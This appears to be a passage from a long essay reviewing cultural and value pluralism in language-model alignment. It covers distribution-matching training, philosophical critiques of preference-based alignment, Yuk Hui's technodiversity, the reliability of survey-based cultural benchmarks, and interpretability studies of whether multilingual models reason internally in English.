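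A model with 3 billion parameters scored 27 on coverage when given an explicit instruction, and 47 after this training without one. It also outperformed Modular Pluralism and a much larger OpenAI model. The reference lists are the weak point, because a language model wrote what Fu and colleagues call human perspectives, and people reviewed them afterwards. The trained model gets no credit for expressing a view that the first model left out.

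Jo's own method is the simplest and aims at distributions. He gave a very small Llama model poll questions along with the share of Americans who chose each answer. Training minimised

−Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

where P is the human share for each answer, Q is the model's probability, and the sum runs over all answers and questions. This quantity is lowest when Q equals P. For the annotators who split 70–30 over the eldest child, the ideal result would be a model that gives the two replies 70% and 30% of the time, instead of almost never giving the minority's.

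The average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. But Jo got it down to 0.17 just by making the model less confident in all its answers, which teaches it nothing about what people think. The training carried over better to topics more closely related to the ones the model had learned. A version he trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

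Dierking and colleagues combine the two kinds of training by keeping the usual reward and adding a penalty when the mix of views across the model's replies drifts from a target mix. In their mathematical analysis, a view in the target never disappears completely, however heavily the developers weight the reward. Early experiments are consistent with this. The developers still have to choose the target, which could be a country's poll results, equal shares or any other mix.

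### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Poll answers and annotators' choices record what people prefer, but several philosophers and AI researchers think preferences are the wrong basis for alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most alignment work is "preferentist", meaning it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying them as far as possible. The main objection is that preferences leave out the "thick" content of values. Words like "gratitude" and "cowardice" are thick because they both describe and judge an action. Suppose two eldest children both prefer to stay at home, one out of gratitude and the other out of fear of the relatives. An annotator would record the same preference for both. But if the relatives no longer minded them leaving, the frightened child would probably leave and the grateful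 one might not, and even before that, good advice would have been different for each.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects their choices. Someone who values contact with friends may lose it by scrolling through a feed, but a system that learns from their clicks registers only that they want more of the feed. Preference rankings also contain no reasons that a system could apply to new cases. The paper argues that writing values down as ordinary text doesn't solve the problem either, because the text doesn't clearly define what a value is or how values fit together. It proposes a "thick model of value" with more structure than preferences or ordinary text.

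The objection is strongest against distributional pluralism, because a model could reproduce every percentage in the German survey without any grasp of why Germans disagree. It is weaker against an Overton answer, which can include people's reasons. The objection is also closer to Hui's thinking than most alignment research is, since gratitude toward parents is easier to understand as a response to something in the world than as an item in a ranking.

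*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one against another. One test that Sorensen and colleagues propose asks a model to adjust the balance between several objectives on request, for example by giving each a numerical weight. They concede that this test, like most of machine learning, is incompatible with the view that values can't be traded off. No choice of weights would represent the values of a family that refuses to trade care for parents against anything else.

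*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour and found 75 that treat alignment as combining and optimising preferences. These papers usually capture values only indirectly, through ratings. The criticism of this approach therefore applies to a large group of papers but well under half of those reviewed, and the review covered only one archive of language-technology research. It also found a more basic problem: many papers never specify which values or norms they mean, or whose.

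A defender of the three pluralisms can argue, as Wu and Bodhwani do, that describing opinion is a separate task from deciding how to act on it. A model that estimates what Germans think succeeds if its percentages are accurate, whether or not the majority is wise. This is a good defense of simulated polls, but not of chatbots that give advice, because their developers have to decide how to act on the opinions.

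In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) accept that preferences are often shallow and try to steer models by values directly. A user can request named values at chosen strengths, such as a lot of benevolence and a little achievement. To check the result, language models rank texts by how strongly each expresses a value, and the rankings are converted into scores from −10 to 10. This method was more stable than asking the models for a score directly, but their scores for the same text still disagreed on whether it supported or opposed the value in 29% of cases, down from 48%. A benevolence strength of 6 also records more than a preference does, but it doesn't distinguish the grateful child from the frightened one.

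The best defence of preferences may be that people can state them without an interpreter. If a system is to respond to the gratitude behind a choice, somebody has to decide that the motive was gratitude, and a designer's theory of values could easily override what the person says. Preferences leave out much of the reason for a choice, but people can use them to contradict the designer's theory.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* avoids some of this difficulty by not trying to copy anyone's values. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Shared standards of this kind often work for human professionals. A patient can trust a doctor of another religion because both know what a doctor is supposed to do. The proposal works less well where people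 disagree about the role itself. For example, a liberal designer might expect a family adviser to help the eldest child find out what the child wants, while a Confucian designer might expect the adviser to speak up for the parents, who are not in the conversation. People in Seoul could perhaps agree on one of these roles, but they would then be deciding what the assistant is for, which none of the three pluralisms measures.

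## Diversity of values and diversity of technical systems

An assistant's purpose, the values it expresses, and the way engineers build it are separate matters. Three imaginary cases illustrate the distinctions.

### Three imaginary cases

Two AI models can express different values even when their technical design is identical. Suppose a laboratory in Seoul trains two models with the same architecture, next-token training objective and chips, but on different libraries. In the first library, most writers praise children who stay with their ageing parents, while in the second, most praise children who leave. When someone describes an eldest child's dilemma over whether to stay, the first model recommends staying and the second recommends leaving. If the engineers had swapped the libraries, the recommendations would have been reversed.

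Suppose that one copy of a model runs on binary chips and another on base-three chips. Such hardware is possible, since Soviet engineers built a base-three computer called Setun in the late 1950s. The two copies have the same weights and, rounding errors aside, compute the same probabilities. Each copy's owner sells it by subscription as a general assistant. The eldest child would notice no difference between the two, though an electrical engineer would find plenty to compare.

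In the last case, the same model, with the same weights, runs in two places. A company offers it to individuals as a private adviser and counts it a success if they keep paying. A family mediation centre uses it only when the parents, the siblings and a mediator are all in the room. The staff have it list what each person stands to lose, never let it recommend anything, and count it a success if the family still keeps to its agreement a year later. Given the same text, the model would compute the same probabilities in both places, but people consult it for different reasons and judge differently whether it helped.

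In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg describes a similar case in France. The French telephone company designed the Minitel, a home terminal, for searching databases, but many subscribers used it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, companionship and sex. Feenberg thinks such differences in use change what a device is, because they guide how engineers later redesign it. If he is right, the company's AI model and the mediation centre's would probably not stay identical for long.

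### Five levels of difference

Two AI systems can differ at five levels:

| Level | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs | A chatbot advises the eldest child to stay if its system prompt mentions Korea, and to go if it doesn't |
| Data and weights | One model learns mostly from Korean text, another mostly from English text |
| Objective and evaluation | One developer trains a model to give the reply that annotators prefer, another to match the full spread of answers in a survey |
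| Architecture and hardware | One machine computes in binary, another in base three |
| Purposes and institutions | A company sells a private adviser, while a mediation centre uses the same model with whole families |

A difference at one level doesn't always lead to differences at the others. A new objective normally changes the weights and outputs too, but new hardware can leave everything else the same.

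Hui's work suggests which of these levels matter to him, though he does not use them himself. *For a Philosophy of Technology in China* (Lovink, 2017), an interview with Hui, includes his claim that technics differ "ontologically and cosmologically" as well as in function and appearance. Cosmology, for Hui, concerns people's place in a larger order, so a cosmological difference belongs mainly with purposes and institutions. An ontological difference concerns what people take to exist. In an AI system it would show most clearly in the objective and evaluation, where developers decide what to count. Hui's definition of cosmotechnics includes the phrase "through technical activities", so a new purpose that had no effect on how people build, test or use a system would probably not qualify as cosmotechnics.

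New hardware alone would not produce technodiversity, because a faster Korean-designed chip, like better 5G, would only speed up the existing industrial agenda. In the abstract for a lecture hosted by the research centre CREATe (2025), Hui complains that people have accepted this "industrial agenda" without having the means to change it. He offers technodiversity as an alternative to both speeding up and slowing down.

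Hui helped design a social network that differs from Facebook in concept but hardly at all in hardware. In *Collective Individuation*, Hui and Halpin (2012) observe that Facebook's basic unit is the individual profile and that it treats social life as a set of ties between individuals. They trace this picture partly to the psychologist J. L. Moreno, who mapped the relationships among girls at a New York training school and used the map to reduce the number of runaways. Their alternative network takes the group project as its basic unit. Users have to belong to a project to get full use of the site, and groups can merge or split. The network could run on ordinary servers, with encryption that prevents even the people who run them from reading a group's data. IRI, a French research institute founded by Stiegler, planned a working prototype with money from the Office of Naval Research Global,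 which funds research for the US Navy.

This network would differ from Facebook in its ontology, because it starts from groups, and in its evaluation, because success means that a group reaches its goal. It is less clear whether it would embody a different cosmotechnics. Assigning tasks and tracking progress are already common in office management, and the design doesn't connect the group to any larger order.

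### Choices that come before alignment

Bashir places alignment "downstream" of the choices already built into a technology. He cites Tom Mullaney's book *The Chinese Typewriter*, about how the concept of a machine limits what it can do and for whom. A typewriter with a key for each letter suits an alphabet, but Chinese has thousands of characters. Asking whose values the machine should reflect would not have helped anyone type Chinese on it. Bashir does not accuse Gabriel of overlooking this, and thinks Gabriel would be among the first to want many people's values in the design process. But in Bashir's view, earlier value judgements have already narrowed what designers can imagine.

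Such choices can do harm that nobody intended. *Mediation is Message* compares the bias of technology to that of everyday objects designed for right-handed people without any prejudice against left-handed people. The political theorist Langdon Winner gives another example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants and shakes off the fruit, and breeders produced harder, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The machine reduced the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but at more than $50,000 each, it made sense only for large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner concludes that the harvester embodied a social order, even though nobody had plotted to create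 one. He adds that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their early choices.

Winner distinguishes flexible technologies like the harvester, which people could have designed or organised differently, from those that seem to need a particular kind of politics. The atom bomb, for example, requires a strict chain of command whoever owns it. Language models look more like the harvester. Few organisations can afford to train the largest ones, but a mediation centre could run a small one under its own rules.

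Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers of technology have paid too much attention to single artefacts and their immediate social effects. The tomato harvester is a good reason to take a wider view, because it led breeders to change the tomato. Localization could similarly change cultures if developers come to favour the parts that multiple-choice tests can measure.

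Feenberg is more hopeful that people can revise such choices. In the nineteenth century, American steamboat boilers often exploded. Philadelphia first consulted experts about safer designs in 1816, but Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852, and about 5,000 people died in the meantime. Owners protested at the cost of safer boilers, but once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, people came to see these as part of a boiler rather than an optional expense. Feenberg calls the social judgements built into a design its "technical code". If a rule required AI assistants that give family advice to consider the parents who are not in the conversation, people might likewise come to see this as part of what a working assistant does.

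A computer scientist might reply that computers are a special case because they are universal. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that, given the right program, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind could. The hardware is neutral in the sense that an ordinary computer with enough memory and time could compute whatever a Confucian designer wanted.

This is a good argument against looking for technodiversity in chips but a much weaker one against Bashir, because Turing's result doesn't determine what people will choose to compute or how they will judge the results. The argument also leaves out cost. Today's chips make some kinds of neural network cheap to train and others expensive, and developers prefer the cheap ones.

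### Whether localization only reskins one system

A sceptic could make the case against localized models in three steps:

1. Technodiversity requires a difference in what technology is for and how people understand it.
2. Localized models share their architecture, training objective, chips and benchmarks with other language models.
3. Changing a model's outputs leaves all of these untouched.

The sceptic concludes that localization only gives one system a new skin.

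The requirement of a different purpose comes from Hui, but Feenberg's example of two early kinds of bicycle gives it some independent support. One had a high front wheel, which made it fast but unstable, and suited sportsmen. The other had equal-sized wheels and suited people who wanted safe transport. They shared many elements, but Feenberg calls them different technologies because they met different needs. In this case, the difference in purpose also affected the design. Without some condition like that, the requirement would be too easy to meet, because using an existing tool for a new purpose would be enough to found a new technical tradition.

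The requirement also does not depend on national borders. Hui pointed out to Romero Contreras (2025), in *Técnica, individuación y mediación*, that Heidegger found two kinds of technics within Europe, Greek *technē* and modern technology. Two groups in Seoul could therefore differ more from each other than a Korean company does from an American one.

The sceptic's second step is broadly right about architecture and training objective, especially where developers start from Llama's weights. It is weaker on benchmarks, since local developers can write their own. The shared chips hardly matter if hardware is neutral, because two systems can then use the same chips for different purposes.

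*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that different training data would be enough to give a model a different understanding of the world. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then asked again after saying that they were from Iran, and once more in Persian. The pictures still looked much alike, each with an isolated trunk, symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Someone who thinks of trees as a network linked underground by fungi would probably have drawn something else. The researchers also put 14 questions to four older chatbots and concluded that other views of what exists were present in the training data but stayed mostly hidden. They asked each chatbot each question only once, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, a model could have read a great deal of Korean writing about families and continue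 to treat the eldest child as an individual with a personal choice to make.

Haghighi and colleagues also mention N'TOO, a system that doesn't fit the sceptic's description. The artist Stephanie Dinkins trained it on oral histories she recorded with her family. She says talking to it can be like talking to a two-year-old. It would presumably do terribly on standard benchmarks, but Dinkins values its limited, quirky and sometimes insightful answers.

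When a developer writes a system prompt, it initially changes the model's outputs and leaves everything else untouched, but that may not last, as the Minitel shows. Hui told Lovink that Chinese painters and calligraphers traditionally learn by copying celebrated works, and that some eventually develop their own style. A team that fine-tunes Llama today may be at a similar copying stage.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The sceptic also has to assume that systems with the same architecture, objective, chips and benchmarks must have the same purpose, and the mediation centre is a counterexample.

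People have used the same ink and paper to write sutras, tax registers and love letters, which differ in more than appearance. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that generative AI belongs primarily to the history of writing, and that comparisons with human thought should come second. If that is right, a shared architecture may limit the diversity of AI models no more than a shared alphabet limits the diversity of texts.

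This is probably the best answer to the sceptic, but it works for only part of a language model. Writing and print are not entirely neutral. Hui notes that what Kant called the public use of reason depended on printing. Writing also preserves some practices much better than others, and a butcher like Pao Ding could write down little of his skill. But people can write down one side of the eldest child's quarrel as easily as the other, and the next-token formula works equally well on both. A finished assistant is different, because training on annotators' preferences can make the minority's reply very rare.

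A team that borrows only an architecture can still decide for itself what counts as a good answer, whereas a team that borrows a finished assistant also inherits its makers' idea of a good answer and may change little more than surface details. The charge of reskinning is fair against the second team, but not against the mediation centre, which changed no weights but decided for itself what would count as good advice. For most localized models, whether the charge is fair depends largely on how their developers decide that a model has become more Korean or more Thai.

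## What surveys measure when they measure cultural alignment

Most researchers measure a model's cultural alignment with an opinion survey. They ask the model the survey's questions and define alignment as how closely its answers match those of people in a country such as Korea or Thailand.

### Scoring one question

The questions usually come from the World Values Survey or from a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. His 24 questions place countries on six scales: acceptance of unequal power, individualism versus collectivism, "masculinity" (roughly, competition) versus "femininity" (care), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. He derived the first four from surveys of IBM's employees.

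The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Choose questions that make sense for a model, leaving out those about the respondent's own health or income.
2. Tell the model to answer as a typical person from a given country, using one of the listed options.
3. Turn the answer into a number and measure its distance from the answers of people in that country.
4. Average the distances over all the questions.

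Suppose the question is whether adult children should live near their parents, with options from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). In an imaginary country, 40% of people choose 1, 30% choose 2, 20% choose 3 and 10% choose 4. A model playing a citizen of that country answers 2.

If the researchers compare averages, the distance is zero, because the people's average is 0.4×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.2×3 + 0.1×4 = 2, the same as the model's answer. If they instead measure the gap between the model and each person, as a fraction of the largest possible gap (three steps), and average those gaps, the distance is (0.4×1 + 0.3×0 + 0.2×1 + 0.1×2)/3, or about 0.27. If they count only exact matches, the distance is 0.7, because 70% of people gave a different answer from the model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists earlier studies that used each kind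 of measure.

### How much the format matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether trivial changes to the questions affect the results. They gave 180 poll questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some runs they reversed the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In others they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the data. A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, but a model that looks closer to Japan than to Germany might look closer to Germany with the options reversed.

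Newer models still have this problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), changing the order of the options changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to World Values Survey questions and 22.6% of the smaller Haiku 4.5's. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), however, found only small differences between several wordings of the instruction to answer consistently. But the models in that test were given half of a real person's answers, which is much more information than the name of a country.

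Asking models for decisions instead of opinions may give more stable results. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% when the prompt was reworded, while decisions about scenarios varied by only 2.5%. But in a hiring test by Khan and colleagues, decisions were sometimes sensitive to the prompt. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version, and asked models which they preferred. Requiring a reason before the rating shifted preferences substantially for long-term orientation (an effect of 0.770) but hardly at all for unequal power (0.015).

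They also tested whether a country's position on a few of Hofstede's scales predicts its position on the rest. The models answered as people from 65 countries, and a program grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two scales matched the grouping based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem is extrapolating from a few scales, not something specific to language models. Collectivist answers alone are therefore not enough to show that a model is "aligned with Korea."

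The most striking result came from the test of national personas, where the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries, and still 1.94 times with an automatically optimised prompt. These ratios need careful interpretation, since the human figures were presumably national averages, which lie close together because individual differences cancel out. A single Korean would probably also be further from the Korean average than the Japanese average is.

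The answer options in a survey can even create a finding. Earlier research forced GPT-4o to choose whom to save and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The forced choices may still show how the model breaks ties, which would matter in a system that had to choose, but they are poor evidence of a settled ranking. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

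Even the way a program extracts a model's answer can change the conclusion. Libovický compared a small Mistral model's answers with Americans' answers by mean squared difference. When the model reasoned before answering and the program sampled many answers, the difference was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When the program always took the most probable next token, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the largest gap between two countries in the comparison, which was 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

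Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions correlate as people's do. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may, for example, be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral setup that best matched people's average answers got those averages roughly right, but its correlations were much further from the human ones than any two countries' were from each other.

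### Predicting a people's answers

The instruction to "answer as a person from Egypt" is only one way to bring in a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares it with saying that the user is from Egypt and with asking how someone from Egypt would answer. The score is

d(ordinary answer, human answers) − d(answer with the country named, human answers)

where d is distance, so a positive score means that naming the country brought the model closer to its people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.007 when the user named their country, 0.031 when it played a person from the country, and 0.073 when it predicted such a person's answer. The last figure is about a fifth of the original gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly the same in all three cases.

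Localized models were no better at prediction than general models. Jais, a small Arabic model, scored −0.022 on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four general models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. By this measure, an American model is more aligned with people in those countries than a model built for Arabic. Airavata, a Hindi model, roughly matched Claude on India but scored well below GPT-5.4.

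A test of predicting survey answers rewards knowledge about a people, which an outsider can have. A good anthropologist could predict how villagers would answer without sharing any of their views, and a large model has read far more about Egypt than a small one. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) warn in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that current models have probably also seen the World Values Survey's questions and its published results.

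### Country as one influence among several

Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey instead, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. Ten recent models answered each question 20 times, and the most common answer counted as the model's. The researchers then scored every respondent's agreement with every model. For each question the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

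and a person's overall score is the average over the questions.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how much people agreed with a model, depending on the model. Fifteen social factors together, including education, income and religion, explained about as much or less. Country and social factors combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, which left most of the variation unexplained. On a subset of 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for most of the models.

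Nationality is still related to how much the models agree with people. Their average agreement with people in Sweden and people in Bulgaria differed by 0.09, a larger gap than between Protestants and Muslims (0.05) or any other social groups in the study. Adjusting for differences in the countries' social make-up left the national gaps almost unchanged. But the models also agreed more with educated and financially comfortable people, which a score for a whole country would hide.

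The two models with the highest average agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

### Higher alignment, lower diversity

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, examined what happens when developers train models to do well on such surveys. They fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as other respondents. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

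Both of their measures use a similarity score S. For two answers y and y′ on an ordered scale with n options,

S(y, y′) = 1 − |y − y′| / (n − 1)

For unordered options, S is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average of S(model playing person p, real answer of p). Diversity is the average of 1 − S(model playing p, model playing p′), where p and p′ come from different countries. Both averages are multiplied by 100.

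The question about living near one's parents shows how alignment and diversity can conflict. Suppose a person from one country answers 1 and a person from another answers 3. A model that answers 2 for both gets an alignment of 67 and a diversity of 0. A model that reverses the answers, giving 3 and 1, gets a diversity of 67 but an alignment of only 33. When a model can't predict how two people's answers differ, the middle answer is therefore safer for its alignment score.

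Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. The models' diversity scores started between 17.5 and 31.2 and all fell below 11, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. One version of Gemma 2 ended with a diversity of 0.5, meaning it gave practically the same answers whoever it was playing. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of the real respondents had said "trust somewhat".

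The study has several limitations. The models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and all the prompts were in English, even for personas from China or Bolivia. Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer. A model that had perfectly learned the 40–30–20–10 split in the imaginary country would therefore answer 1 every time, so some of the lost diversity may survive in the probabilities. This probably doesn't explain all of the loss, since in the trust example the models settled on an answer that wasn't the most common one among people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network, but they present their evidence from neuron activity as an interpretation rather than proof.

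The human figure of 37.9 is also a doubtful target. It comes from comparing people from different countries, who also differ in age, class and temperament. If two people from the same country differed by 35 points on average, nationality would account for only about 3 of the 37.9. People who match on every detail in the prompt can also disagree, so even the best possible guesses for each persona would vary less than real people's answers. Even so, the fall happened in all six models and fits the other evidence that fine-tuning narrows the range of a model's answers.

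### What the questions leave out

The standard procedure defines culture by nationality and stated opinion, and respondents can state only the opinions listed as options. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 well-known tests of culture and bias in language models, many of which don't use surveys. It finds that six treat national borders as the borders of cultures, and that one puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Six take the majority's judgement as the correct answer, so disagreement within a culture counts as error. Anthropologists usually see such disagreement as part of the culture, as in the eldest child's case, where both sides are Korean.

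Surveys also record what people say in an interview and miss much of what they do. When the eldest child's parents say they will be fine, whether to believe them depends on how people in that place make and refuse offers. Measuring how many people agree with a duty of care doesn't show this. Surveys miss skill too. A researcher who learned that Pao Ding strongly agrees that good work is important would still know nothing about how he uses his knife.

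Many studies also leave out language by asking every question in English. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used language as the only clue to culture. They asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine the opinions of random people on a topic, then compared the share of those opinions in favour with survey results. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did so only in English.

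A survey score measures only a model's outputs, which is its main limitation for judging whether localized models are different technologies. A developer could raise the score with a one-sentence system prompt or with years of local training, and the score would not show which. A high score therefore can't refute the claim that localization only changes the surface of one system.

There is still a good case for using surveys. *SDUs DAISY* (2026), which introduces a test of Danish culture, accepts that culture is hard to measure in a simple way but calls it "untenable" to avoid systematic assessment. Without measurement, it would be hard to contradict a developer who called a model neutral. Even a crude measure can detect a large bias. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which five GPT models all gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and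 Protestant European countries. Wightman and colleagues found a similar slant within Europe, in models from American, French and Chinese companies.

These findings are more trustworthy than a ranking of models because they compare many groups of people with the same set of answers. The choice of format can still affect them, and Wightman and colleagues note a long-running dispute over whether people in different countries understand survey questions in the same way. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) sensibly treats such measures as "partial windows". They are useful for finding out which groups a model represents poorly, but much less useful for certifying that a model is aligned with a particular culture, such as Thai culture.

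### Tests built on local knowledge

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that survey statistics are mostly irrelevant. Portuguese people love fado music whatever their education, so sorting them by education and opinion misses something they share. For an alternative test, nine students who grew up in Portugal wrote questions that anyone raised there should be able to answer, such as which town is the capital of stone soup. The questions don't name Portugal, because people talking to a chatbot don't usually say which country they mean.

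On the resulting 327 questions, a large Llama model fine-tuned for Portuguese got 39.8% right, compared with 25.7% for the original Llama. On a test the researchers adapted from an existing international one, which is the usual approach, the gap was under 2 points. For a smaller pair of models, the gap was under 2 points on both tests, so the new test showed the effect of local training more clearly only in the large model.

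When Branco and colleagues told the models to assume a Portuguese context, the original Llama rose to 63.3% and overtook the fine-tuned version, which scored 60.9%. Local training had apparently made the model assume Portugal by default rather than teaching it more about the country. This helps a user in Lisbon, but a system prompt can do the same. The test is limited, since it covers only facts with a single short answer and the guidelines encouraged writers to choose questions that ChatGPT would get wrong.

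Other researchers let communities decide what counts as a good result. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) bases its criteria on community members' experience of the objects and on how they want others to see them. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) recommends considering people's interpretations of images alongside numerical scores. Both papers concern images, but their approach changes how models are evaluated as well as what they produce, and could in principle change what developers train them to do.

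AlKhamissi and colleagues want to go further by testing models as an ethnographer would, observing how they handle competing norms in situations that cultural insiders have helped to design. They would also record disagreements between people instead of averaging their answers. In the case of the eldest child, researchers could have a model talk with the parents, the siblings and the child in turn, then ask families in Seoul what it got wrong. This would test much more of what matters in the case than a question about duty does. But it would be slow and hard to repeat, and the researchers would still have to decide which families to ask.

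## Whether multilingual models work internally in English

Surveys and quizzes test only what a chatbot writes. A chatbot could write fluent Korean advice about ageing parents but work it out in English first. If most chatbots worked this way, it would be much harder to rebut the criticism that localization only changes the surface of one system. Researchers have therefore examined the calculations a chatbot performs between receiving a question and answering it.

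### The logit lens

A language model passes text through a series of processing steps, or layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it has a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state h by a table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

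p = softmax(W_U h)

The logit lens applies this last step to earlier layers. (Logits are the scores before softmax.) Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can multiply one from the middle of the model by W_U and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-70B as it completed the French sentence "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). The model continued with *eau* (water) and *lac* (lake), then began a new sentence about *le soleil* (the sun). All three nouns appeared in English in the middle layers before they appeared in French. Small grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not appear in English first.

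The lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it would produce a word even if a hidden state belonged to no language, much as GPT-4o had to rank nationalities when a survey didn't offer "no preference" as an option.

### Translating into English, or using concepts near English

The debate began with Llama 2, a 2023 model that Meta trained mostly on English text. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave it short lists of French words with their Chinese translations. Each list ended with a French word, such as *fleur* (flower), and a blank for its translation. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no clear answer in any language until about layer 40. From there to layer 70, the English word was the most probable. The Chinese word became the most probable only in the last ten layers.

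Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw much more English in training. This would explain why the model appears to translate through English. Much of the hidden state in the middle layers pointed in directions that have almost no effect on the choice of the next word, so the state contained much more than an English word.

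The difference matters for words that don't translate well. A model that actually translated into English would lose whatever the English word left out. That would be very little for "flower", but it might be a lot for *hyo*, the Korean word for a child's devotion to parents, because "filial piety" is a stiff and approximate equivalent. If the model instead used a concept that was only close to the English phrase, that concept could still include the meaning the phrase leaves out.

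Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for such concepts by activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and watching how the output changes. Llama 2 translated the German word for "book" into Italian in the first run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. When a state from an early layer of the first run was copied into the second, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". A state from layers 12 to 16 made it produce *limone*, the Italian for "lemon", and a later one made it produce *libro*, the Italian for "book". The model had apparently settled on the output language before the concept.

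This still leaves open whether the concept of a book is tied to a particular language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" across prompts in several languages and inserted the average. The model translated better than before, whereas averaging should have made its translations worse if each language had its own version of the concept. The result also held for other models, including Qwen 1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

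In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude uses some of the same features for English, French and Chinese. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as smallness. In one experiment, the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in each language, then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. English still had an advantage, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words, while other languages relied more on additional features.

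Those connections may explain much of what the logit lens finds. The lens converts a middle-layer state directly into output words, skipping the later layers where the model would normally switch to French or Chinese. A shared concept with a strong link to the word "water" would therefore show up as English even if its content were not especially English.

Schut and colleagues disagree that the concepts are neutral. They had four models write 720 sentences each and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the middle layers, which happened mostly with nouns and verbs. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Mandarin is a particularly useful case because it has its own script, whereas "water" in a middle layer could be either Dutch or English. Aya was also the only one of the four with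 Mandarin among its listed training languages, which fits the idea that broader training reduces the use of English in the middle layers.

Their other evidence comes from steering vectors. To make a model write about love, for example, a researcher can subtract its hidden state for "hate" from its hidden state for "love" and add the difference to its hidden states as it writes. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for many topics from sentences in five languages. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. If the concepts were shared equally across languages, they argue, the source language shouldn't matter.

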